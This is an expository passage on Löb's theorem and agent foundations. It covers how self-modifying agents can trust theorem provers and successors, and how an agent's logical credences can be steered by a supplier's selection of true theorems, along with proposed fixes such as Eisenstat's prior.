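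Löb's theorem blocks the step from □A ("PA proves A") to A. The conditional "if PA proves that 8,051 is prime, then 8,051 is prime" is true, since PA does not prove that 8,051 is prime. But if PA could prove this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 8,051 is prime. PA already proves that 8,051 is 83 × 97, so it would be inconsistent.

The proof uses three facts about □:

- If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A, because PA can verify any particular proof.
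- PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
- PA ⊢ □A → □□A, which is the first fact again, now proved inside PA.

It also needs a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A". The *diagonal lemma*, a general method for constructing self-referential sentences, provides an L for which PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A). Now assume PA proves □A → A.

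1. From the definition of L, PA proves L → (□L → A).
2. The facts about □ turn this into □L → (□□L → □A).
3. PA also proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □A.
4. By the assumption, □A gives A, so PA proves □L → A.
5. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so PA has just proved L.
6. PA can verify that proof, so it proves □L.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give A.

If A is "0 = 1", the assumption means that PA is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

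These steps also show that the agent can't save much work by proving that one particular report is trustworthy. They convert any proof that the report is trustworthy (□A → A) into a proof of A that is at most polynomially longer. If every proof of A is astronomically long, so is every proof of □A → A.

An agent could add to PA the axiom that whatever PA proves is true, and then use every lemma the PA prover displays. But Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system too, so the agent couldn't use lemmas from a prover that had added the same axiom. Schwarz argues that a similar limit would apply even to a mind that no machine could imitate. If such a mind is aware of what it believes, it can't consistently believe that its beliefs are consistent.

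### The thesis advisors

Fallenstein uses a parable to explain why the block might be reasonable. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. When you ask for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor. She has made sure that her advisor uses the same system of reasoning as she does and states a theorem only after proving it. But the advisor heard the theorem from her own advisor, who heard it from his, and the chain goes back forever because human history in this world has no beginning. Everyone in the chain has carefully checked their own advisor, but nobody has proved the theorem except by citing someone else.

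If □A → A were always available, each of these mathematicians would have a valid proof. Fallenstein makes this precise with PA*, a system that contains PA and, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if PA* proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, PA* proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

In a sound system, each advisor can vouch only for someone using a system weaker than their own. Fallenstein is fairly sure, but has not formally proved, that the chain of advisors would then have to end with someone who had proved the theorem directly. Fallenstein concludes that any way around Löb's theorem needs a quantity that falls with each step back along the chain and can't fall forever.

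Fallenstein expects Eliezer Yudkowsky to object that there are no infinite chains of advisors, and answers that ordinary mathematics can still describe infinite worlds. If a rule of trust broke down in such a world, an agent could turn a description of the failure into a finite proof of a contradiction. PA* is an example, since its inconsistency doesn't depend on how long history has lasted.

The chain can also run through one agent's memory. A commenter on Fallenstein's post imagines a program that has stored the note "a proof of X exists" without the proof. It accepts X on Saturday because it accepted X on Friday, and it accepted X on Friday because it had accepted it on Thursday, and so on. A real program has a first day, but someone could have typed in the note that day. An agent that relies on its own records therefore has to know where each entry came from, as well as how the agent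 itself reasons.

### Agents that build their successors

The puzzle comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 manuscript by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. They considered an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve some goal. The agent may want to build a successor that follows the same rule, or rewrite its own program to reason faster. A property *tiles* if each agent passes it on to the next, like a pattern repeating across a floor.

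Trusting a successor's future proofs is harder than using one lemma. The successor hasn't found these proofs yet, so the first agent can't check them. It has to establish in advance that every action the successor proves safe is safe, which means proving □safe(X) → safe(X) for every X. Löb's theorem prevents this unless the successor uses a weaker system, and the successor's own successor would then need a still weaker one. The problem belongs to what Soares and Fallenstein call *Vingean reflection*, the study of reliable ways to reason about agents more intelligent than the reasoner.

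Trusting one's predecessors is easier than trusting one's successors. As another commenter points out, the first advisor could prove theorems in some fixed system, and each later advisor could accept the previous one's theorems as axioms. The systems get stronger over time, so the chain can be any length. But an agent designing its successors has to trust an unlimited number of future generations.

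Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive strength. Weaver finds the constructions clever but notes their "nonstandard flavor", and suspects this is unavoidable.

### Counting how many times "provable" appears

Weaver's simplest suggestion leaves the agent's logic alone and changes when it may act. The agent may take action X if it proves any of these:

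safe(X), □safe(X), □□safe(X), …

Suppose the screen shows A, and the agent has proved that A implies X is safe. It can prove □A from what it knows about the prover, and □(A → safe(X)) from its own proof. Together these give □safe(X), so it may take action X even though it hasn't proved A. If PA proves only truths, the rule permits only actions that PA could have justified directly, because whenever PA proves □safe(X), a proof of safe(X) exists.

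But the prover might adopt the same relaxed standard. It would then display A after finding a proof of A, or a proof that A is provable, or a proof that this is provable, and so on. The agent could conclude only that A is provable to some depth n, and the rule doesn't apply because the agent can't name that depth. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky both objected that the agent again seems unable to trust a system that reasons just as the agent does.

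Displaying a number n next to A solves the problem. A prover that relies on another prover showing "A, 1,584" must show at least 1,585. The number therefore falls with each step up the chain of advisors, as the parable requires, so a chain that starts at 1,585 reaches the person who proved the theorem within 1,585 steps. Everyone along the chain can use full PA.

Weaver gives two cases that the rule still doesn't cover. In one, the agent proves "A is true or A is provable". Either alternative would justify acting, but the agent can't prove either one. In the other, it proves that every instance A(0), A(1), A(2), … is provable, and wants to act on "A(n) for every n". That step isn't valid in PA in general. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". PA can prove that each instance is provable, because either n codes no such proof, and a finite check shows it, or n does, in which case PA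 is inconsistent and proves everything. Concluding "A(n) for every n" from this would prove that PA is consistent.

Deleting the word "provable" wherever it occurs can turn a truth into a falsehood. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the two references to proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

Weaver's full proposal adds a new predicate, *assertible*, for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. Among its axioms are:

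- if A, then A is assertible;
- if "A or B" is assertible, then A is assertible or B is assertible, and conversely;
- if every instance of a general claim is assertible, then so is the claim, and conversely.

Weaver leaves out the principle "if A is assertible, then A" because it would lead to a contradiction. Take a sentence K that says "K is not assertible". If K were true, it would be assertible by the axiom above ("if A, then A is assertible"), which is what K denies. So K is false. The omitted principle would then imply that K is not assertible, and hence that K is true. Weaver also has to give up the law that every sentence is true or false for sentences about assertibility.

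The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and an agent that may act on A may also act on "A is assertible". This covers both difficult cases. A is assertible if it is either true or provable, and a general claim is assertible if every instance of it is provable.

Weaver shows that if the arithmetic axioms are true, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible. Consistency alone isn't enough, because PA together with "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but the corresponding system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

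Weaver returned to the omitted principle in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025). He rejects it as an axiom but allows it as a rule of inference: once you have proved that A is assertible, you may conclude A. With the axiom, you would accept the conclusions of all proofs in advance, including proofs that use the axiom, whereas the rule applies only after you have a proof.

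For agents that build successors able to act, Weaver gives each agent a depth one lower than its predecessor's, without end. These conditions are consistent because any finite number of them can be satisfied together, but no sequence of ordinary whole numbers satisfies them all. The depth therefore falls at every step, as Fallenstein wanted, but never reaches zero. It is safer to let the second agent prove theorems but not act, as with the prover and its screen.

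### Reports that give the length of the proof

The prover could also display the length of its proof. Write □ₙA for "A has a PA proof of at most n symbols". For any particular sentence A and number n,

PA ⊢ □ₙA → A.

For any sentence A and number n, PA proves that if A has a PA proof of at most n symbols, then A. If A has such a proof, PA proves A and therefore the conditional. If it doesn't, PA proves that too, because there are only finitely many strings of at most n symbols to check, and the conditional follows because its premise is false. So an agent that reasons in PA and sees a report that A has a proof of one million symbols can, in principle, use A as a lemma.

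Checking every string is infeasible because there are more than 2^1,000,000 of them. In the 1980s, the logician Pavel Pudlák studied how much shorter proofs can be for sentences of the form "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols". He found that PA can prove each of these sentences using a number of symbols bounded by a fixed power of n. He and Harvey Friedman also showed that the proofs need at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. Pudlák later brought both bounds close to n for suitable systems with finitely many axioms.

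A guarantee that covers any lemma the prover might display must also cover "0 = 1", so the lower bound applies to it. Where the work required is close to n, an agent that wants to use one lemma would do about as well by asking for the proof and reading it.

The guarantee saves work when the agent can reuse it. One way to construct it is to define truth for formulas up to a certain size and show that every line of a short proof is true, which covers many lemmas at once. If the guarantee takes about as much work as reading one million-symbol proof, an agent that adopts a thousand lemmas with proofs of that length does roughly a thousandth of the work of reading them all.

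Adding an axiom takes even less work. If A is the statement that no number passes some mechanical test, an agent that accepts "PA is consistent" as an axiom can infer A from □A. If some number did pass, PA could verify that it did, so PA would prove both A and its negation. But the agent has to accept an axiom that PA can't prove, and it can't use this argument for a prover that works with the same axiom.

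Could one proof cover all lengths at once? Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that Löb's theorem returns if it does. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then

if PA ⊢ "for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then PA ⊢ "p(k) for every k above some bound".

The separate guarantees for each n escape this because there is no single proof behind them, and they get longer as n grows.

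Critch applies the bounded theorem to two copies of a program called FairBot, which play a game where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. FairBot looks for a proof of fewer than k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. When k is large, both copies cooperate. FairBot's design guarantees that if there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, they will cooperate. The theorem uses this guarantee to show that such a proof exists. The result is surprising because each copy seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both will run out of symbols and defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them answered incorrectly at first.

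Here □ₙA → A (if A has a proof of length at most n, then A is true) holds because the programs act on the proof. A supplier can use the same effect to mislead an agent about its own choice.

Critch left the choice of proof system open, subject to some conditions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify one in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They use PA with two constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and measure proof length in symbols. They verified their results, including the one about two copies of such a program, in the proof assistant Lean.

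They also distinguish three claims that a report might conflate: that A has no proof of at most k symbols, that PA proves this, and that PA proves the negation of A. When a search for a proof of at most k symbols fails, PA can prove that it failed, but that proof may need more than k symbols. An agent with the same budget as the prover may therefore be unable to confirm the prover's report that it found no proof.

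### Naming the proof

*Justification logic* replaces "A is provable" with "t is a proof of A", written t:A. Artemov and Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, describe the original version, the Logic of Proofs, which Artemov introduced in 1995. Two of its axioms are

- t:A → A
- s:(A → B) → (t:A → (s·t):B)

By the application axiom, if s proves "if 83 × 97 = 8,051, then 8,051 is composite" and t proves "83 × 97 = 8,051", then s·t names a proof that 8,051 is composite.

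The first axiom resembles the principle that Löb's theorem rules out, but t:A names a specific proof, while □A means only that some number codes one. For any particular t, PA proves the conditional "if t is a proof of A, then A". If t is a proof of A, PA proves A, and if it isn't, PA proves that it isn't, and either result implies the conditional. PA can't in general prove the conditional for every t at once. The length guarantees had the same gap between proving each case and proving all cases at once.

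Artemov and Kuznets propose a test for logical omniscience. An agent passes, meaning it is not omniscient, if someone could recover a proof of A from any valid statement of the form "A is known" in time polynomial in the length of that statement. Standard logics of knowledge fail the test unless P = NP. Justification logics pass because they replace "A is known" with "t is a proof of A", where the name t records how to build the proof. The statement must also say which axioms the basic symbols in t stand for, because otherwise a short name could stand for an unlimited amount of information.

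Artemov and Kuznets acknowledge that this makes statements longer, and for a hard theorem, t may be enormous. Justification logic therefore gives the agent a sound way to accept what amounts to a certificate, but it does not help when the screen shows only A.

### Treating the report as probable

A commenter objected that neither the obstacle nor Weaver's solution would seem to hold if the theorem prover had even a tiny chance of error. Real provers run on imperfect hardware, so an agent could just treat A as very probable. Fallenstein agreed that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities, but replied that nobody yet understood how to assign them to logical statements. The problems might disappear for a reasoner that used probabilities, but there was no strong reason to expect that. An agent studying another program's source code would probably still use deductive logic to do so.

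Another commenter proposed lowering confidence with each link and occasionally asking for the full proof. If each of 1,585 advisors independently has a one in a thousand chance of passing on an error, the chance that the theorem arrives without one is about 20%. If someone reliably rechecks the proof every hundred links, that chance never drops below about 90%. An endless chain without a recheck gives the theorem no support, so this approach deals with the parable without counting layers of provability.

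Armstrong's *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013) examines Löb's theorem with "provable" replaced by "has a credence close to 1". The standard proof then fails. Paul Christiano and colleagues had argued that a coherent assignment of credences can describe itself almost exactly, and a commenter noted that any such assignment must violate the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* welcomed Christiano's result but cautioned that it didn't yet remove the obstacle, because someone still had to find a version that a computer could run and show a self-modifying agent using it. That caution was reasonable in 2013, though logical inductors have since given researchers a computable way to assign such credences.

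Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Armstrong's observation. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. The paper proves that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if it can't predict what it will later do.

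The assumptions are strong. One requires the agent, before it knows which option is best, to estimate the value of its future choice as at least as high as the value of that option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent with limited computation usually can't know that. Demski and colleagues leave uncertainty about unfinished computations as an open problem.

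A later research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, loosens this assumption. It shows that if the agent's estimate is too low by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, self-modification can look better than staying unchanged by at most ε. For agents that learn from repeated decisions, the note argues that the average error shrinks to zero, though occasional large errors are still possible. The main version of the result also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation gives it no evidence about its choice in another.

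Demski has since turned to agents that update on what they learn. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress. The question is when one inductor should trust the other. *what comes with cheap math* describes the same project and expresses the hope that it will help show when self-improving AI systems are likely to go well or badly.

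This research is mostly about whether to leave another reasoner in charge of decisions. The agent reading the report has the narrower problem of deciding how much credence to give the lemma. It could face this problem even if it were satisfied with the prover's design.

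## True theorems chosen by someone else

Suppose a theorem prover never makes a mistake, and an agent believes every theorem it displays. For a large class of agents, whoever runs the prover can still push the agent's credence in an unproved sentence as low or as high as they like by choosing which theorems to display. Abram Demski published this result in 2016 in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. The simplest version is mainly the work of Scott Garrabrant.

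Demski mentions a milder case from real mathematics. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. People who learn this may become less confident of the axiom, because they find this consequence hard to believe. Someone who wanted them to doubt the axiom could tell them about this theorem and omit the axiom's more welcome consequences.

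### Halving the odds

The theorem is about an agent that has a credence P(S) in every sentence S of arithmetic. It assumes three things:

- A program can compute the credences.
- They are *propositionally coherent*, meaning that they obey the probability axioms as far as the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" goes.
- No theorem of PA has a credence of zero.

The agent learns theorems by conditioning on them, much as in Hacking's and Pettigrew's accounts of logical learning. It needn't be able to recognise them as theorems.

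Let A be a sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, and write ¬A for "not A". The supplier finds a theorem B that the agent doubts if A is true, so that P(B | A) ≤ 1/2. It then announces "A → B". This is a theorem as well, because anything implies a theorem. The agent's new odds for A are

P(A | A → B) / P(¬A | A → B)

= P(A and (A → B)) / P(¬A and (A → B))

= P(A and B) / P(¬A)

= P(B | A) × P(A) / P(¬A)

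≤ 1/2 × P(A) / P(¬A).

The second line applies the definition of conditional probability and cancels P(A → B) from top and bottom. The third uses propositional coherence, since "A and (A → B)" is equivalent to "A and B", and "¬A and (A → B)" is equivalent to ¬A. The fourth uses the definition of conditional probability again, and the last uses P(B | A) ≤ 1/2.

The announcement removes the possible worlds in which A is true and B is false. Since A is true in all of these worlds, only A loses weight.

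Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.8 in A, and that each time the supplier finds a theorem with a credence of exactly 1/2 given A and the earlier announcements:

| Announcement | Weight left on A | Weight left on ¬A | Odds of A | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| A → B₁ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| A → B₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A → B₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
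| A → B₄ | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.20 |

The agent started by thinking A four times as likely as ¬A, and now thinks ¬A four times as likely as A. Yet the four announcements have no bearing on A, since each would be true whether A was true or false.

The agent never sees a coincidence remarkable enough to suggest that something odd is going on. The weights in the last row add up to 0.25, which is the credence it gave beforehand to all four announcements being true. This figure never falls below 0.2, however far the supplier lowers the agent's credence in A, because all the implications hold if A is false.

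The supplier can repeat the step any number of times, because the updated credences still meet the three conditions. In particular, every theorem T still has a positive credence, because "T and (A → B)" is also a theorem and so had a positive credence before the update.

### Why the agent must doubt some theorem

The proof requires that the supplier can always find a suitable B. Suppose it couldn't, so that every theorem of PA had a credence above 1/2 given A. If PA refutes a sentence, its negation is a theorem, so the sentence would have a credence below 1/2. One could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing the agent's credence and checking whether it was above or below 1/2. Sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes could fall on either side, but the check would give an answer for every sentence.

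No program can do this. Two sets are *recursively inseparable* if no computable set contains all of one and none of the other. *Theory Recursive_Inseparability*, a formal treatment in the proof assistant Isabelle, credits the logician Raymond Smullyan with the term and traces the idea to J. B. Rosser's work on the provable and refutable sentences of PA.

One can prove the part needed here with a sentence about the agent itself. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that is equivalent in PA to "the agent's credence in R, given A, is at most 1/2". The next step is to compute that credence.

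- If it is at most 1/2, then R is true, and PA can prove R by retracing the computation. So R is a theorem that the agent doubts, and the supplier can use it as B.
- If it is above 1/2, then PA can refute R by retracing the computation. So ¬R is a theorem, the agent's credence in it is below 1/2, and the supplier can use ¬R as B.

A supplier that has the agent's program can therefore construct B directly instead of searching for it. Logicians call the two sets *effectively inseparable*, which means a program can find a counterexample to any proposed way of separating them. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (2022) gives the provable and refutable sentences of PA as a natural example.

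(This assumes that the agent can compute its credences exactly. If it can only approximate them as closely as it likes, a similar argument gives a B whose credence is at worst slightly above 1/2, and the supplier may need a few more announcements.)

A better computer wouldn't protect the agent, since the argument applies to any credences that a program can compute. The agent also can't start out certain of every theorem. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that the most accessible credences of that kind are *limit computable*. A program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right credence, but no one can ever tell how close the latest estimate is. Mercier et al. consider such credences useless to finite beings.

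Mercier and colleagues instead suggest the weaker requirement that an agent be certain of B once it has learned A and "A → B". The agent in the table already satisfies this, as every propositionally coherent agent does. The requirement may still be sensible, but it doesn't stop a supplier from steering the agent.

### Pushing the credence back up

To raise the agent's credence in A, the supplier does the same thing to ¬A. It finds a theorem B with P(B | ¬A) ≤ 1/2 and announces "¬A → B". This at least halves the odds of ¬A, so it at least doubles the odds of A. Four exact doublings take the agent from 0.2 back to 0.8. (Demski writes the announcement as "C → A", where C is a sentence that PA refutes. With C as ¬B, this is the same implication turned round.)

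If PA never settles A, the supplier can alternate between the two steps forever, and the agent's credence never converges. The supplier can do the same with a sentence that PA does settle, until the agent learns the answer. So the problem matters even if it doesn't matter what an agent believes about sentences nobody can prove or refute.

This could cost the agent a lot of money. Suppose the supplier already has a proof of A but withholds it. Halving the agent's odds on A twelve times lowers its credence from 0.8 to just under 0.001. The agent will then sell, for a tenth of a cent, a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true. The supplier buys a thousand tickets for a dollar in total, reveals the proof, and collects a thousand dollars.

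In Demski's own version of the theorem, the agent learns "PA proves T" instead of T itself, and trusts PA to prove only truths. This agent is slightly harder to manipulate. The supplier can lower its credence in A only if it gives some credence to PA refuting A, and can raise it only if it gives some credence to PA proving A. An agent certain that PA leaves A undecided is therefore safe from this method, but an agent can be certain of this for only a few conjectures.

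### Misleading oneself

Demski is more concerned about the agent's own theorem prover than about hostile suppliers. The prover also determines what the agent learns next. An agent that investigates a conjecture by working out its consequences will collect many theorems of the form "A → B" and few of the form "¬A → B". Are there rules for choosing which proofs to look at that would keep the agent from misleading itself?

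The order doesn't have to be cunning to do harm. Demski noticed soon afterwards that it is enough to go through all the theorems of PA, B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and announce "A → B" for each of them. After n announcements, the original odds of A have been multiplied by

P(B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ | A).

This factor falls to zero as the list continues. Suppose instead that it approached a positive limit L without going below it. It would eventually be less than 1.5L. From then on, every remaining theorem would need a credence of at least L/(1.5L), or 2/3, given A and the theorems announced so far, because otherwise the factor would drop below L when that theorem was announced. The agent's credences would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

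So an agent can't protect itself just by predicting what the supplier will announce. Even if it has far more computing power than the supplier and guesses most of the announcements correctly, the list will still drive its credence in A towards zero, as long as its credences are computable and it learns nothing else.

One reader of Demski's post suggested following each "A → B" at once with an announcement of the form "¬A → B", so that the two effects roughly cancel. When B is the same in both, the pair is equivalent to B, and the odds of A change by a factor of

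P(B | A) / P(B | ¬A).

If the agent doubts B equally whether A is true or false, the factor is 1 and its credence in A ends up where it began. This is an improvement, but it fails for theorems the agent finds much more surprising if A is true than if A is false.

### "X" and "the supplier said X"

When Demski discussed the theorem at MIRI, someone compared the agent to a person estimating the mix of colours in a ball pit from balls that somebody else picks out. The person should draw different conclusions depending on whether the picker chooses at random or looks for red balls. The agent in the table learns that "A → B" is true, but ignores the fact that somebody chose to say it.

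In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern study this mistake in the three prisoners puzzle. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will die, and each has a 1/3 chance of surviving. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says "b". If a conditions on the fact that b will die, his chance of survival rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But it would have risen just as much if the jailer had said "c", so a could apparently have improved his chances without asking.

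Prisoner a should condition on what the jailer said. Suppose the jailer tosses a coin to choose between b and c when both will die. Then

P(a survives | jailer says "b") = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3.

If the jailer instead avoids saying "c" whenever he can, hearing "b" does raise a's chance of surviving to 1/2. Hearing "c" would mean that b survives and a dies.

Conditioning on a fact gives the same answer as conditioning on its announcement if the agent was equally likely to hear that announcement in every world where the fact is true. When there are finitely many worlds, each with positive probability, this condition is also necessary. Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely.

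The same reasoning can help the agent in the table. Suppose it knows the supplier's method, which is to take a sentence B that PA proves or refutes, then announce "A → B" if PA proves B and "A → ¬B" if PA refutes it. Suppose also that the agent's credence in B is 1/2 whether or not A is true. Then it is equally likely to hear "A → B" whether A is true or false, so hearing it leaves its credence in A at 0.8. If it had conditioned only on the truth of "A → B", its credence would have dropped to 0.67. When A is false, both implications are true and the supplier's method selects one of them, just as the jailer has to select a name when both b and c will die.

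Reading the proof can have a similar effect. The easiest way to prove "A → B" is to prove B first, and an agent that reads such a proof learns B as well as the implication. The theorem therefore applies most directly to agents that adopt sentences from a screen without seeing the proofs.

An agent with a correct model of its supplier cannot expect to be steered in a particular direction, because the average of the credences it might have after an announcement, weighted by how likely each is, equals its present credence. But a correct model is hard to get. The prisoners' story leaves out what the jailer does when both b and c will die. In other cases, as Grünwald and Halpern point out, the agent can't list everything the supplier might have said. The list may also be too long to use. If each of 100 people is sick or healthy, there are already 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds, before counting what somebody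 might say about them.

*Updating Probabilities* is about facts in general. So is *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which best illustrates what happens when people ignore selection. It simulates a propagandist who looks through scientists' results for ones that favour a false theory and passes only those on to policy makers. The policy makers add these to what they hear from scientists directly. In many scenarios, the scientists converge on the truth while the policy makers become almost certain of the false theory, although every result they received was real. Part of the effect comes from double counting, since a policy maker may receive the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist.

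### A prior over announcements

Demski knew in 2016 that the agent ought to model its source, but had not found a good way to do it. Sam Eisenstat found one, which Demski described in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The agent acts as if the announcements came from a random process:

1. Give every sentence S a fixed positive probability μ(S), so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Draw a sentence using these probabilities.
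3. Discard it if it contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone, and otherwise add it to the list.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

The agent's credence in S is the probability that S appears anywhere on the list. If the seventh announcement is S, the agent conditions on "the seventh sentence on the list is S", which is more specific than "S is true". A program can compute these credences to any desired accuracy.

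Suppose the announcements so far rule out neither S nor ¬S. Then the probability that the next sentence is S is at least μ(S), since discarding other sentences can only raise it. For the same reason, the probability that the next one is ¬S is at least μ(¬S). The agent's credence must therefore satisfy

μ(S) ≤ P(S) ≤ 1 − μ(¬S).

If μ(A) and μ(¬A) are both 0.05, no selection of theorems can move the credence in A outside the range from 0.05 to 0.95 until the announcements settle A. A supplier that had lowered the credence to 0.2 could halve the odds at most twice more, bringing the credence to 0.11 and then 0.06. A third halving would bring it to 0.03, which is below the bound.

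A small example shows why announcements lose their force. Leave aside every sentence except A, B and their negations, and let

μ(A) = μ(¬A) = 0.1 and μ(B) = μ(¬B) = 0.001.

The agent begins with a credence of 1/2 in A. The supplier then announces "A → B". The next sentence in the agent's imagined list may be A or ¬A, which settles the question. It may be ¬B, which now rules out A, or it may be B, which leaves A and ¬A equally likely. The credence in A is therefore

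(0.1 + 0.001 × 1/2) / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.498.

Conditioning only on the truth of "A → B" would have reduced the probability of A to 1/3. The agent expects to hear about A itself long before it hears anything about B, so being able to refute A by refuting B hardly matters. The supplier would have more effect with a B that has a large μ, but there are only a few such sentences.

The credences also settle in the long run. Some finite set of sentences includes A and ¬A and is large enough that all the sentences outside it have a total probability of 0.001. If μ(A) and μ(¬A) are both 0.1, the imagined process will draw A or ¬A before anything outside the set more than 99% of the time. There are only finitely many ways to make the sentences in the set true or false, so the agent must eventually stop learning new connections between them from the announcements. After that, its credence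 in A can barely change.

If the supplier eventually announces every theorem of PA, the agent's final credences are consistent with PA. They depend only on which sentences the agent has heard, not on their order. This answers Demski's worry about misleading oneself, but only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit-computable credences also applies here, because the agent has no general way to tell how close it is to its final credences.

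The bounds also protect much less than they appear to. Since the probabilities add up to 1, μ(S) and μ(¬S) can both be 0.01 or more for at most 50 questions. For almost every other sentence, the bounds are so close to 0 and 1 that they exclude nothing of practical interest. It is also hard to justify protecting some sentences and not others that look similar, so that the agent has a firm opinion about whether 1,000,002 is the sum of two primes but not about whether 1,000,004 is.

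A more serious limitation is that an agent with this prior doesn't learn general patterns. After a thousand announcements of the form "A → B", it doesn't suspect that somebody wants to discredit A, and still expects the next sentence to come from μ. It also doesn't generalise about numbers. If it heard, one at a time, that each of the first million even numbers above 2 is the sum of two primes, its credence that the next one is too would hardly change unless somebody announced a law connecting them.

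In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel (2018) tried to add this kind of learning. Appel's agent also draws programs at random and treats them as possible rules about which lists of sentences can occur. It throws out any program that rejects the announcements so far, takes too long, or rejects both a sentence and its negation. If the remaining programs disagree about whether S or ¬S comes next, the agent picks one at random, with probability proportional to the total weight on each side. Every announcement eliminates some wrong rules, so the true ones should come to dominate.

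Appel described the expected benefits as "handwaving" and soon found a gap. A rule that really holds can still lead the imagined list to a point where it forbids both S and ¬S. The agent would then expect the rule to stop applying at some point, even if it had always held so far. Appel suggested a repair but didn't fully work it out.

### Learning from an honest speaker

In 2020 Demski gave a reason to think that no Bayesian agent can combine rich learning with trust in what it hears. The argument is informal, and Demski labelled its conclusion "Theorem(/Conjecture)". It is about a listener who hears a speaker make one statement after another, and it concludes that the listener can't have all of the following:

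- **A rich set of hypotheses.** For any list of sentences that a program could produce, the listener gives some credence to the speaker producing that list.
- **Belief in the speaker's honesty.** P(X | the speaker says X) = 1.
- **Minimal consistency.** P(X) + P(¬X) ≤ 1.
- **Computable beliefs.**

Suppose the listener has the first three properties and a credence of 0.001 that the speaker is following a certain program that lists all the theorems of PA. Suppose also that the speaker is following it, and that the listener's other hypotheses together give each new statement a probability of 1/2. Each statement then doubles the listener's odds that the speaker is following the program. The odds start at 1 to 999 and reach 2,048 to 999 after 11 statements, a credence of about 0.67.

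The program will eventually list every theorem. So for any theorem, the listener now has a credence of at least 0.67 that the speaker will state it at some point. Since the listener believes whatever the speaker says, its credence in the theorem itself is also at least 0.67. By minimal consistency, its credence in any sentence that PA refutes is at most 0.33. The listener's credences therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, so no program can compute those credences.

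This is surprising because the listener may find it easy to predict the speaker's next statement. The program might be simple and slow, and the listener could run it alongside the speaker. The difficulty is that the listener must account now for everything the speaker will ever say. Distinguishing "X" from "the speaker said X" therefore doesn't fully solve the problem for a bounded agent, even though it works perfectly for the three prisoners. Eisenstat's prior avoids the problem because its hypotheses about the speaker are so poor.

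Demski considers several objections, including that perfect honesty is unrealistic. The listener only has to give some credence to the speaker's being perfectly honest, though, for its beliefs conditional on that honesty to be uncomputable, which is almost as bad. The speaker's statements also represent the listener's observations, and selected evidence can mislead without being false.

One could go further and deny that any observation is perfect evidence for what it seems to show. Demski doesn't find this reply attractive but has no strong argument against it. The reply seems weaker than Demski allows. If the listener thinks that whatever the speaker says has a 99% chance of being true, its credence in each theorem is still at least 0.67 × 0.99, or about 0.66, and the argument still works. To avoid the argument's conclusion, the listener would have to trust the speaker much less about some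 sentences than about others.

Another objection is that a speaker who recites theorems is a logician's example with little relevance to the physical world. Demski replies that the argument uses hardly any logic beyond the fact that a sentence and its negation are not both true. Even when each of a speaker's statements is easy to predict and there are only finitely many possibilities, it can be hard to work out what the statements imply. In that case, the question is how much computation the listener needs, not whether a program could do it at all.

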